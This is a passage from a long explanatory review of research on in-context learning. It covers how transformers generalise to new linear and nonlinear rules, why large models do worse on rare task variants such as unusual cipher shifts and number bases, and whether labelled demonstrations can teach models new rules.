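Wang and colleagues also trained one transformer on all three families and tested it on four new ones, including cubic rules and sums of a linear and a quadratic rule. On each new family, it did about as well as the best of the transformers trained on a single family. They proved, for an idealised model, that the choice among familiar rules depends on how well each rule fits the demonstrations and how closely its training inputs resemble those in the prompt.

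This pattern has exceptions. The best familiar fit to a wave on a slope would be a line or a wave, but the mixed model of Yadlowsky and colleagues often produced neither. Their model trained only on lines did roughly find the line of best fit.

### New labels for a familiar rule

Large models can sort texts under invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", which looks like learning a new task. Wang and colleagues built a numerical version to test whether the models really are learning one. A linear rule turned each input into a score, and rounding the score gave a category. Each category had a label from a long list, and the labels changed from prompt to prompt. To answer a query, the model had to work out the query's category, find a demonstration from the same category and copy its label.

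The team trained three transformers on label ranges of different sizes, then tested them on labels outside all three ranges. The transformers trained on wider ranges handled the new labels better. But when the team replaced the linear rule with a quadratic one, a wider training range no longer helped, even though the prompt usually contained the correct label to copy.

On the ticket desk, a model that has learned to copy arbitrary labels could presumably handle the odd codes. But if it has no suitable rule for deciding who must act, it may match the tank ticket to the wrong demonstration and copy its code.

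### How many training tasks are enough?

The straight-line models were trained on millions of rules, but that doesn't show how many they needed. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of linear rules in the training data. They compared the resulting transformers with a memorizing predictor, which considers only the training rules, and a generalizing predictor, which considers all linear rules.

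With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor and did poorly on new rules. With more rules, they moved towards the generalizing one. Giving them more training sequences without adding rules made them better at new rules only when the number of training rules was above a threshold, which lay between 16,384 and 32,768. Below it, the extra training pushed them back towards the memorizing predictor. Adding data without adding variety may therefore make a model worse at unfamiliar tasks.

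These figures are for eight input numbers. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, reaching about 65,000 rules for 32 inputs. This growth is surprisingly modest, because the space of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules, so a larger model may need to train on more rules before it stops relying on the ones it has memorised.

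Wang and colleagues object that such test rules are only mildly novel. The training and test rules came from the same bell curve, and differed only in that training used a limited sample. They trained transformers on up to a million linear rules, far above the threshold, and tested them on quadratic rules and small networks. Adding more linear rules did not improve performance on these tests.

A harder test is to leave a whole region of the family out of training. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* does this with linear rules that have ten coefficients each. The coefficient vectors all have the same length, so each rule is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training rules came from a cap around one pole. The cap's size is the angle from the pole to its edge, so a cap of 90° covers half the sphere and one of 180° covers all of it.

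Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, where the coefficients are almost the reverse of those at the centre of the cap. An ideal Bayesian predictor limited to rules from the cap could not do this. The threshold rose to about 135° with noisy answers, but it did not change with the number of layers or inputs.

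The transformers generalized a little less than the angle suggests. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere, so they had to generalize to only the remaining 6%. But in three dimensions the same cap contains 75%, and the threshold was still around 120°, so coverage alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Specialising helped narrowly trained models inside their own cap, where they needed fewer demonstrations than least squares because training had biased them towards rules near the pole. The same bias caused errors on rules outside the cap.

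The number of training rules mattered too. Across 480 transformers, those trained on too few rules failed on new rules even inside the cap. Those trained on many rules succeeded only inside the cap when it was small, but succeeded everywhere when it was large.

In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear rules. They found that more variety in training can lower or raise the error, depending on how well the training tasks align with the test tasks. Their measure of alignment also predicted the performance of more realistic transformers.

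### Combining known rules

Some new tasks combine old ones. Suppose the input is two numbers, a and b. If every training rule uses only a, the model learns to ignore b, and when the demonstrations follow the rule y = 3b, it will answer zero for every input. But if half the training rules use only a and half use only b, the model learns to use both, and it can handle y = 2a + 3b even though no training rule combined them.

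Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved a general version of this for a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention. If all the training rules lie in a single space of r dimensions and the test rules lie in a space at an angle θ to it, then the error with very long prompts is

r·sin²θ + σ²,

where σ² is the unavoidable noise. For r = 5 and no noise, the error is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, where the model misses the rule entirely. If the training rules come from both of two perpendicular spaces, the dependence on θ disappears. The model can then reach any rule in between, including regions where it never saw a single training rule.

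In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that their model cannot learn rules outside the span of its training rules, which is the set of all rules that can be made by scaling the training rules and adding them together.

The span can't fully explain the results for larger transformers. The rules in even a small cap on the sphere span all ten dimensions, yet transformers trained on small caps failed outside them. Lying within the span seems necessary for generalizing to a new linear rule, but a transformer may still learn something narrower if that works better on its training tasks.

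Results also conflict somewhat on which combinations work. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, a GPT-2 model trained on multiples of three cosine waves, one wave at a time, could then predict mixtures of all three. This seems to contradict the failure with lines and waves. One difference is that the three cosines had fixed frequencies, so the model only had to find three coefficients. The waves used by Yadlowsky and colleagues could have any frequency, and no fixed list of coefficients describes them all.

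The results for sums of linear and quadratic rules are harder to explain. Kwon and colleagues had similar success with a set of polynomials that includes a straight line and a parabola, but Wang and colleagues' transformer gained little from knowing both families. The size of the problem may be the reason, since Kwon's task has three coefficients to find and Wang's has 40. Wang's transformer also trained on small networks, which may have given it an easier way to approximate the sum.

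### What carries over to large models?

Most of the disagreement comes from using "new task" to mean different things. The encouraging results are mainly for new members of a family the model was trained on, such as a line with unfamiliar coefficients, while the discouraging ones are mainly for new families, such as a curve for a model trained only on lines. Training on a wider variety within a family helps with new members of it but, as far as these experiments show, not with a new family unless the known family can imitate it.

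For language, nobody knows where one family ends and the next begins. The company's private rule might be a new member of a family the chatbot has seen many times, rules for sorting messages. Or it might belong to a new family, because the model has to work out what someone will need to do about each message. The experiments with numbers avoid this problem because the researchers decide in advance what counts as a family.

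The thresholds have no direct counterpart in a chatbot, because nobody can count the tasks in a collection of web pages or measure the angle between two of them. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose models, also describes the evidence on training diversity as coming from settings narrower than in-context learning in general. Even replacing exact numbers with tokens can interfere with training. When Yadlowsky and colleagues did this for their one-input task, the model barely learned anything.

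Unlike the small models, which must answer in one step from number pairs alone, a chatbot can read an explanation of the rule and write out intermediate steps. Its training also covers vastly more families, so the closest match among them may be very good. Raventós and colleagues suggest that moderate variety in the training data might let language models solve many tasks quite unlike their training text.

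Wang and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that a large model that succeeds at a seemingly new task may have seen similar ones in training. The warning is fair, but it is almost impossible to refute while the training data remain secret, because any success can be put down to familiarity. Experiments give more direct evidence. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, Llama models did little better than guessing on one artificial rule, but in other experiments, different large models did learn rules that their training made unlikely.

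## Are large models less accurate on rare versions of familiar tasks?

Large models from 2023 were much less accurate on rare versions of familiar tasks than on common ones. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer, have since closed most of the gap on short, mechanical tasks. The gap reappeared on harder tasks, at least in an early reasoning model.

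Researchers compare a model's accuracy on a task it can already do, such as sorting words alphabetically, with its accuracy on a variant that is rarer in ordinary text, such as sorting them in reverse. The prompt usually states which variant to use, so most of these experiments don't require the model to work out a new rule.

### Rare ciphers, orderings and formulas

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do worse on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones, because both models learned mainly by predicting the next word of internet text. Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?".

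A shift cipher has 25 possible shifts, three of which are common online. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in forums, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the simplest example. McCoy and colleagues gave the models 100 encoded sentences for each shift, with a prompt that named the shift and included one worked example. GPT-4 correctly decoded at least half the sentences for each common shift, but fewer than 3% for each of the other 22.

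GPT-4 also did worse on the rare version of other tasks:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
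| Write in a secret language | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant | 13% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Pig Latin moves the first consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay", and the invented variant adds "uv" instead.

Many of the wrong answers were fluent. GPT-4 decoded one sentence, encoded with a shift of 8, as "Say what you, think and then be silent." The correct answer was "But this time, there may also be another reason." A user who couldn't read the cipher would have had little reason to doubt GPT-4's answer.

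OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training data secret, so McCoy and colleagues estimated how common each shift was from C4, a public collection of web text. These estimates didn't perfectly match GPT-4's accuracy. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents from C4.

### Unlikely answers

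Accuracy also depended on how likely the correct answer was as a piece of text. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences, but only 13% after the researchers had replaced some words with improbable ones and shuffled the order. When the task was to reverse a list of words, accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was unlikely.

This is surprising, because a cipher has only one correct solution, however odd it sounds. McCoy and colleagues explain it with Bayes' rule:

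p(answer | input) ∝ p(input | answer) × p(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. A model only estimates the first factor, so several answers remain possible. Suppose the letters favour the right word over a similar one by 20 to 1, but the similar word is 100 times as common. The model then favours the wrong word by 5 to 1. This prior over answers is like the prior over tasks that makes a rare task hard to identify from demonstrations.

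An example in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) fits this explanation. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler" with a shift of 3. Moving each letter back three places gives "rakibo", which isn't an English word, but GPT-4o answered "ranker".

### Unusual conventions

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the conventions of 11 tasks but kept the reasoning the same. One task was to add two-digit numbers in an unusual base, such as base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry happens at nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 37 in base 9, a model adds 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so it writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 83. A model that adds in base 10 instead gets 82, which looks plausible but is off by one.

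When told to think step by step, GPT-4 added correctly 98% of the time in base 10 and 39% of the time in base 9. It mostly knew what base 9 meant, since it could name the next number in that base 90% of the time. Other tasks showed similar drops:

- GPT-4 predicted the output of 74% of short Python programs, but only 25% when the prompt said that lists count from 1 instead of 0. This is a much smaller change than an unfamiliar programming language.
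- It judged whether chess openings were legal with 88% accuracy. With knights and bishops swapped, it managed 54%, where guessing would give 50%.
- In logic problems, its accuracy fell only from 99% to 83% when the premises contradicted common sense.

Demonstrations helped considerably. These are GPT-4's scores for two-digit addition with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt:

| Demonstrations | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
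|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 98% | 57% | 74% |
| 1 | 97% | 48% | 100% | 26% | 49% |
| 4 | 99% | 80% | 100% | 68% | 71% |
| 16 | 100% | 88% | 100% | 87% | 89% |

In base 8, which programmers use, one demonstration nearly closed the gap. In base 9, even 16 demonstrations left a gap of about 11 points, and the gains were already levelling off. A single demonstration made GPT-4 less accurate in bases 11 and 16, possibly because these bases use letters as extra digits. The results suggest that GPT-4 had some general ability to add, along with habits that only worked in base 10.

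### Rare numbers

A familiar task can also contain rare terms. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this case in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J's training data is open, so they could count how often each number appeared in it instead of relying on a stand-in such as C4.

The model multiplied numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two demonstrations, it was right 36% of the time on average, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth. The gap for addition was 17 points. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the training data.

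More demonstrations didn't necessarily narrow the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers. In one version of the addition task, a "#" replaced the plus sign, and the model had to infer its meaning from the examples. Going from 2 to 16 demonstrations raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%, but the gap grew from 18 to 39 percentage points because the extra demonstrations helped more with numbers that were common in the training data. The gap disappeared on one very easy task, converting decades to years, where the model only had to append a zero.

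Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the differences in accuracy. Small and round numbers are common in text and easy to multiply, which could explain part of the gap. But ease of multiplication doesn't as easily explain why the model did over 20 points better with 24 than with 23.

### Are the rare versions simply harder?

The same objection applies to the other studies. People would probably also make more mistakes in base 9 or when sorting words backwards. McCoy and colleagues have the best answer to it, because they included several comparisons in which difficulty can hardly be the reason:

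- A shift of 2 lies between shifts of 1 and 3, so it should not be harder than both. GPT-4 scored 82%, 2% and 76% on shifts of 1, 2 and 3.
- If sorting backwards were harder in itself, it should also be harder with numbers. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), and C4 mentions the two orders about equally often. It mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order.
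- The two formulas produce different answers from the same inputs, and one set of answers might be easier to write. When the researchers chose inputs that led to the same answers, GPT-4 still scored 44% on the common formula and 0% on the rare one.
- Several real variants of Pig Latin differ only in the syllable they add to words that start with a vowel. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 23% to 42%, and was higher for the variants that are more common in web text.

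The acronym result is less convincing because picking out a word's second letter may be harder for a model that processes text in chunks of several letters, even though GPT-4 could spell almost any word when asked.

Wu and colleagues admit that they could not fully control for difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. A model that recalls a melody in its usual key and then transposes it also has an extra step. Their best evidence that rarity also matters is that GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but less common. Difficulty may explain some of the drop from base 10 to base 9, but it doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 did so much worse in base 9 than in base 8.

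The studies may also understate the effect of rarity. Web text presumably contains examples of base 9, and a convention absent from training could produce a larger drop in accuracy.

### What reasoning models changed

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their study with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks they compared. When forming acronyms, it was right 100% of the time using first letters and 99.9% of the time using second letters.

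Scores that close to 100% can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with "i", which meant comparing at least the second letters. o1 then did substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also compared ciphers with a shift of 13 and a rarer shift of 12. Accuracy was similar when the hidden sentence was likely, but lower for the shift of 12 when the sentence was unlikely.

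Across the cipher examples, o1 was still much less accurate when the answer was an unlikely sentence. Its accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely.

Rare versions could also take more computation. OpenAI hid o1's intermediate steps but reported how many tokens they contained. On acronyms and ciphers, o1 used far more of these tokens for the rare version, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. On the other three tasks, token counts barely differed. A user who checks only the answers would not notice the extra computation, except perhaps as a longer wait or a higher bill.

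By early 2025, the accuracy gap between common and rare shifts had almost disappeared for single words. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on 25 seven-letter words for each of the 25 shifts. With a simple instruction to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of the words, GPT-4o 80%, and o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, 98%. Even if all ten of o3-mini's mistakes in the 625 words were on the 22 rare shifts, it still decoded 98% of the words with those shifts.

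These were common words, though, so the test doesn't show how o3-mini handles unlikely answers. Longer texts are also harder. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, GPT-4o decoded at most 36% of natural texts without error at a shift of 12. *CipherBank* (2025) tested other ciphers, and no model did well on all of them, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Mistakes in decoding names were common with the Vigenère cipher, which changes the shift from letter to letter.

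Better instructions can partly make up for the missing practice. Chen and colleagues had models write their own instructions after working out a strategy for three unanswered examples. This raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 44% to 61%. Gains were generally larger on the less common shifts, perhaps because the new instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. The method is similar to splitting an unfamiliar task into familiar steps, which Tong and colleagues recommend.

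Small models still show preferences that come from training. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every model clearly favoured some shifts over others, even though random letters are no evidence for any shift. The experiment did not test whether these preferences led to mistakes on real messages.

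The figures for base 9 come from a model released in 2023, and those for rare numbers from one released in 2021, so neither describes current models. A model that can decode 25 different ciphers letter by letter can presumably also carry digits in base 9. Current models are much stronger than o1 and o3-mini, so the remaining gap on such tasks is probably smaller than these results suggest. The size of the gap on harder tasks is less certain.

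Most of these tasks also suit reasoning models unusually well, because the prompt states the rule and the model can apply it step by step. On the ticket desk, the prompt doesn't include the company's rule, so careful reasoning helps only if the model can work it out from the six demonstrations.

### Prompts from other users, places and times

Seegmiller and Preum studied a less artificial kind of unfamiliarity than ciphers and number bases, using real English prompts that people sent to OpenAI's chatbots between April 2023 and May 2024. They grouped the prompts by date, place, and type of user, meaning how early people started using the chatbot and how often they wrote to it.

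They then fine-tuned (further trained) three open-weight models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on some of these prompts and the chatbots' replies. They fine-tuned each model separately on 27 sets of prompts, which produced 81 models. They tested the models in 192 pairings, each matching one set of training prompts with new prompts from another period, place or type of user. For each pairing, a model trained on, say, prompts from Tokyo and another trained on prompts from California answered the same 100 new prompts from California, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

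The model with the mismatched training lost 73% of these comparisons on average:

| Difference between training and test prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The 73% measures how often GPT-4o preferred one model's answer to the other's, not a fall in accuracy. GPT-4o judged helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail as well as accuracy. If both models answer every question correctly but one always gives slightly more useful detail, the other can lose every comparison. The results show that matching the training prompts to the users made a consistent difference, but not how large the difference in quality was.

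The size of the shift doesn't explain the pattern very well. By the study's main measure, prompts from different types of user were the most alike, yet the loss rate on them was almost twice the rate on prompts from different periods. This is probably partly because the rival in the comparisons over time trained on all the earlier months as well as the latest one. If one model trained on months 0 to 2 and its rival on months 0 to 5, about half of the rival's training prompts came from months the first model had also trained on. The models compared across places and types of user had no such overlap.

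Frequent users also tended to reuse the same template. A model trained on their prompts could have learned what a good reply to that template looks like, which is useful but quite narrow.

The study is only weak evidence about much larger models. The model with 14 billion parameters lost about as often as the one with 7 billion, but the largest chatbots are far bigger. They also train on a much wider range of prompts, which probably includes many from every place and type of user in the study. The study varied only the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show what happens when a task is rare in pretraining.

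The results matter more directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' messages. If the heat-pump company did this with tickets from private homes, it should expect its model to give hotels worse answers than a model trained on hotel tickets would. The company couldn't work out from the study how many hotel tickets would get the wrong code.

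## Can labelled examples in a prompt teach a large model a new rule?

Labelled examples in a prompt can sometimes teach a large model a new rule. Large models have learned from such examples to tell two people's private messages apart and to predict the values of newly invented mathematical functions. On another artificial rule, Llama 3 did no better than guessing even after hundreds of examples. Most of the models in these experiments came out in 2024 or earlier, so current models may not share all of the failures. The prompts consisted mainly of inputs with their answers, which give a model less information than a manual or rule book would.

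### Do the labels matter?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) suggested that language models hardly used the labels in their prompts. The researchers gave six models 16 labelled examples each for tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, this typically lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. When every label was wrong, some models still kept more than 90% of the benefit of the examples, but one lost nearly 10 points on classification tasks.

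The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and how to lay out the answer. When the researchers used random English words as labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that had to produce the label. This fits task selection, but it would be a problem for the ticket desk, because a model that doesn't use how codes are paired with tickets can't learn what R2 means.

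Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with open-weight Llama and Falcon models and disagreed. Whenever a model beat guessing with correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. They give four reasons why the earlier study might have missed this:

- It recorded only which label the model chose. The probability of the right label can drop a lot before the choice changes.
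- It used 16 demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows with the number of demonstrations.
- Only one of its models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly.
- On some tasks the models may have been close to guessing anyway, so they had little accuracy to lose.

The second reason is not entirely fair. Min and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations, though only with smaller models, and found similarly small drops.

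### Labels that contradict the training data

A harder test reverses the labels, so that every good film review is "negative" and every bad one "positive". The model has to go against its training, in which "negative" nearly always meant bad. A team at Google tried this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). With correct labels, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 90.3% of queries correctly. When all 32 demonstrations had reversed labels, it gave the ordinary answer only 22.5% of the time, so it followed the reversed rule in up to 77.5% of cases. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers.

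Instruction tuning made it harder for models to follow labels that contradicted their training. When the labels were reversed, Google's PaLM gave the ordinary answer as little as 31% of the time, but its instruction-tuned versions never followed the reversed labels more often than chance. This is a concern for chatbots, which all go through some such training. But instruction tuning helped with meaningless labels like "foo" and "bar", with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest PaLM. Large models lost little accuracy when meaningless labels replaced ordinary ones. The company's codes are a fairly good choice for this reason, since R2 has no everyday meaning for the model to override.

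Kossen and colleagues dispute that large models can fully override their training. The models they tested also followed reversed labels more often than chance, but were much less certain than with ordinary labels. This gap in certainty levelled off instead of closing as the researchers added more examples to the prompt. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first, but made no difference once the prompt held many examples. An ideal Bayesian predictor would keep moving towards the reversed rule unless it gave that rule a prior of zero.

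The two studies differ more in their definitions of overriding than in their results. Even in Google's figures, text-davinci-002 followed the reversed rule about 13 percentage points less often than the ordinary one.

Kossen and colleagues also found that demonstrations near the query influenced the models more. When a prompt contained equal numbers of ordinary and reversed labels, the models' predictions tended to follow whichever kind came last. If the company changed its codes halfway through the year, the order in which an employee pasted old tickets could affect the answers.

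### Rules that the models could not have memorised

Learning reversed sentiment labels still relies on a distinction the model already knows. To test a rule the models could not have known, Kossen and colleagues gave them private messages between two of the paper's authors and had them work out who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing. For the Llama 2 models, accuracy rose with more demonstrations and was higher in larger models.

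*From Words to Numbers* tested numerical rules. Its researchers gave 12 language models 50 demonstrations, each listing a few input numbers and an output, and told them to reply only with the output for a new input. They repeated this with 100 random datasets. In one set-up the rule was linear and only one of three inputs mattered:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
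| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Linear regression has an advantage here because it assumes a straight line, which standard methods such as gradient boosting and random forests don't. Claude 3 Opus nearly matched linear regression without being told that the rule was linear.

The researchers also invented a curve that was unlikely to be in the training data:

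y = x + 10·sin(5πx/100) + 10·cos(6πx/100)

This function is a slope with waves on it, the kind of mixture that the small transformer Yadlowsky and colleagues trained on lines and waves failed on. On this function, eight of the ten best methods were language models, and the open-weight model DBRX beat every conventional method. The inputs ran from 0 to 100, so the 50 demonstrations were about 2 units apart, while the shorter wave repeats only every 33 units. A model could therefore do quite well by following the nearby points without working out the formula. The language models predicted the outputs of random neural networks poorly, though they generally beat crude guesses such as the average of the earlier outputs.

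*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence that models do more than copy a nearby answer. On new functions with several inputs, language models had far lower errors than a method that copies the output of the closest demonstration. Their errors were competitive with those of Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method for fitting unknown curves. According to the paper, these results may not carry over to less controlled settings, such as a new coding task.

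Wang and colleagues point out that the private messages and the numerical rules may resemble tasks from training, such as other authorship puzzles and statistical tables. Even if they do, a model that has learned enough families of rules and can find the right one from 50 demonstrations still gives users good answers.

### A rule that Llama could not learn

Wang and colleagues tried to create a rule unlike any familiar kind. Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers applied a random linear formula to the first 30 of these numbers to sort the tokens into ten classes, and gave each class an arbitrary token as its label. To a person, the prompt would look like a list of random words, each paired with one of ten other random words.

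Llama's accuracy stayed close to 10%, about what guessing would give, even with hundreds of demonstrations. An older model, Llama 2 7B, also failed. Both did much better on a lookup version, in which the same ten pairs kept repeating and the model only had to find the earlier copy. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models may be better at retrieving answers from a prompt than at learning new rules from it.

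The test may be too hard to support such a broad conclusion. Nothing in the prompt revealed which 30 of the 4,096 numbers mattered, and an ordinary statistical method that had to consider all of them would probably also do badly with 1,000 examples. The researchers did show that a GPT-2 model could do the task after training on it, but that version used only 20 numbers per token, so it doesn't show that the original rule could be learned from the prompt alone.

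In another experiment, the demonstrations paired each word with an answer spelled backwards, such as a country with its reversed capital. For the query "France", the right answer would be "siraP". Llama 3 8B was more likely to reverse the query itself and produce "ecnarF". Wang and colleagues attribute this to training, since text that reverses a word is more common than text that answers a question and then reverses the answer. The right answer also takes an extra step, which could explain some of the difference.

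Results were better when the model had to choose between familiar rules. Each sentence in this test had a sentiment, a topic and a location, and the labels were meaningless strings such as "RqF". One prompt might use "RqF" for positive sentences and another for sentences about Asia. With more demonstrations, the model used the right criterion more often. This test is probably the closest of these to the ticket desk, but there the model can find the right criterion only if it already knows it or can construct it.

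### Nine artificial tasks

The largest of these studies, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025; revised February 2026), tests GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. Most inputs were strings of digits or arbitrary symbols, so that the models had to rely on the prompt rather than on the meaning of words.

De Wynter varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 100 and tried several kinds of prompt. Some contained only demonstrations, while others added a description of the task, the program that generated the data, or chain-of-thought demonstrations, which write out the intermediate steps. About 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score about 95%.

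The table gives the highest average across models for each task, the number of demonstrations that produced it, and the score of the best conventional method, such as a decision tree:

| Task | Best average | Demonstrations | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string | 94% | 50 | 87% |
| Check that a path visits every point in a network once | 89% | 100 | Not tested |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 10 | 84% |
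| Tell whether a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 100 | 95% |
| Check that some moves join two parts of a maze path | 77% | 100 | Not tested |
| Check the result of adding and removing items in a stack | 73% | 50 | 72% |
| Check a complete route through a maze | 63% | 50 | Not tested |
| Check that one string is the reverse of another | 61% | 100 | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine's final balance | 16% | 5 | Not tested |

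The first eight tasks have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would give about 50%. The models nearly solved the first task but were not far above guessing on mazes and reversed strings. Accuracy on pattern matching and maze checking differed by 31 points, even though a very simple machine that reads its input once can do both. Success on one artificial task is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed on another of the same formal type.

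The last task requires a number, so guessing would almost never work. For example, if the machine holds 40 units and a customer adds 25, then buys a coffee for 15, the answer is 50. More demonstrations hardly helped with these sums. The models could write only three tokens, except in the chain-of-thought prompts, so they had no room to work through the steps.

In seven of the nine tasks, the best average came with 50 or 100 demonstrations, so a user who gives up after five may stop too early, as in the worked example about counting words. However, some of the improvement was only in format, because de Wynter counted unreadable answers as wrong. Prompts with only demonstrations averaged 43% accuracy under this scoring and 53% when unreadable answers were excluded.

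De Wynter reports that conventional methods beat the language models' average performance in half the tasks, or more precisely, in three of the five tasks on which they were run. The conventional methods learned from 2,000 examples, while the prompts held at most 100. The best single language model beat the conventional method on all five tasks except counting zeros.

The clearest sign of learning came from prompts in which random words replaced the instructions. Scores were very low at first, but with enough demonstrations they came within three points of the best averages on four tasks. Since the instructions contained no information, the models must have learned something from the demonstrations. Prior training was still essential. A randomly initialised model, never trained on any text, scored zero on all five tasks tested, however many demonstrations the prompt included.

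GPT-4o did about as well on average when all its demonstrations had the same label. This result is harder to explain as learning from labels, because such a prompt has no contrasting cases to compare. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning but is a fairly weak form of it.

The benefit of 50 to 100 demonstrations agrees with research on many-shot prompting, which means filling a prompt with far more demonstrations than the usual handful. This became practical when developers built models that accept longer prompts. De Wynter reports that Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2024 that more demonstrations improved performance on both language and non-language problems, although their main results came from a single model. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) adds that Agarwal's group got better results from a variant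 called reinforced in-context learning, in which the demonstrations include written reasoning. The heat-pump company presumably has thousands of old tickets with codes, so it could easily try a few hundred instead of six.

### When the queries differ from the demonstrations

De Wynter also tested the models on data that differed increasingly from the demonstrations. In the pattern-matching task, for example, strings averaged 40 characters in the most similar test set and 179 in the least similar. De Wynter calls the less similar data out-of-distribution, but the shift is between the demonstrations and the queries, not between the training data and the prompt.

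On average, accuracy fell only slightly, by 0.6 (apparently percentage points) for each step between the five test sets, or a little over 2 points from the first set to the last. It fell most with chain-of-thought prompts, by a total of about 6 points on average and 11 for GPT-4o. With only demonstrations in the prompt, it fell by less than 2 points. These averages probably understate the problem, because many scores were already near 50% and had little room to fall.

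Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) used grammar to study demonstrations that fit two rules in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. Their prompts showed how to turn statements into questions. For example, "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" becomes a question when "have" moves to the front. A model could learn to move the main clause's auxiliary verb, which is correct, or the first auxiliary in the sentence. The two rules produce different questions from "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks". The correct question starts with "Haven't", but moving the first auxiliary puts "Have" at the front.

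Most of the models did well on queries that resembled the demonstrations, but their results varied widely on queries where the two rules gave different answers. Training data explained more of this variation than size did. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on program code, did significantly better at forming questions than a Llama 2 model with twice as many parameters. The CodeLlama version also had instruction tuning, so the extra code may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, the comparison shows that differences in training can lead two models to draw different rules from the same demonstrations.

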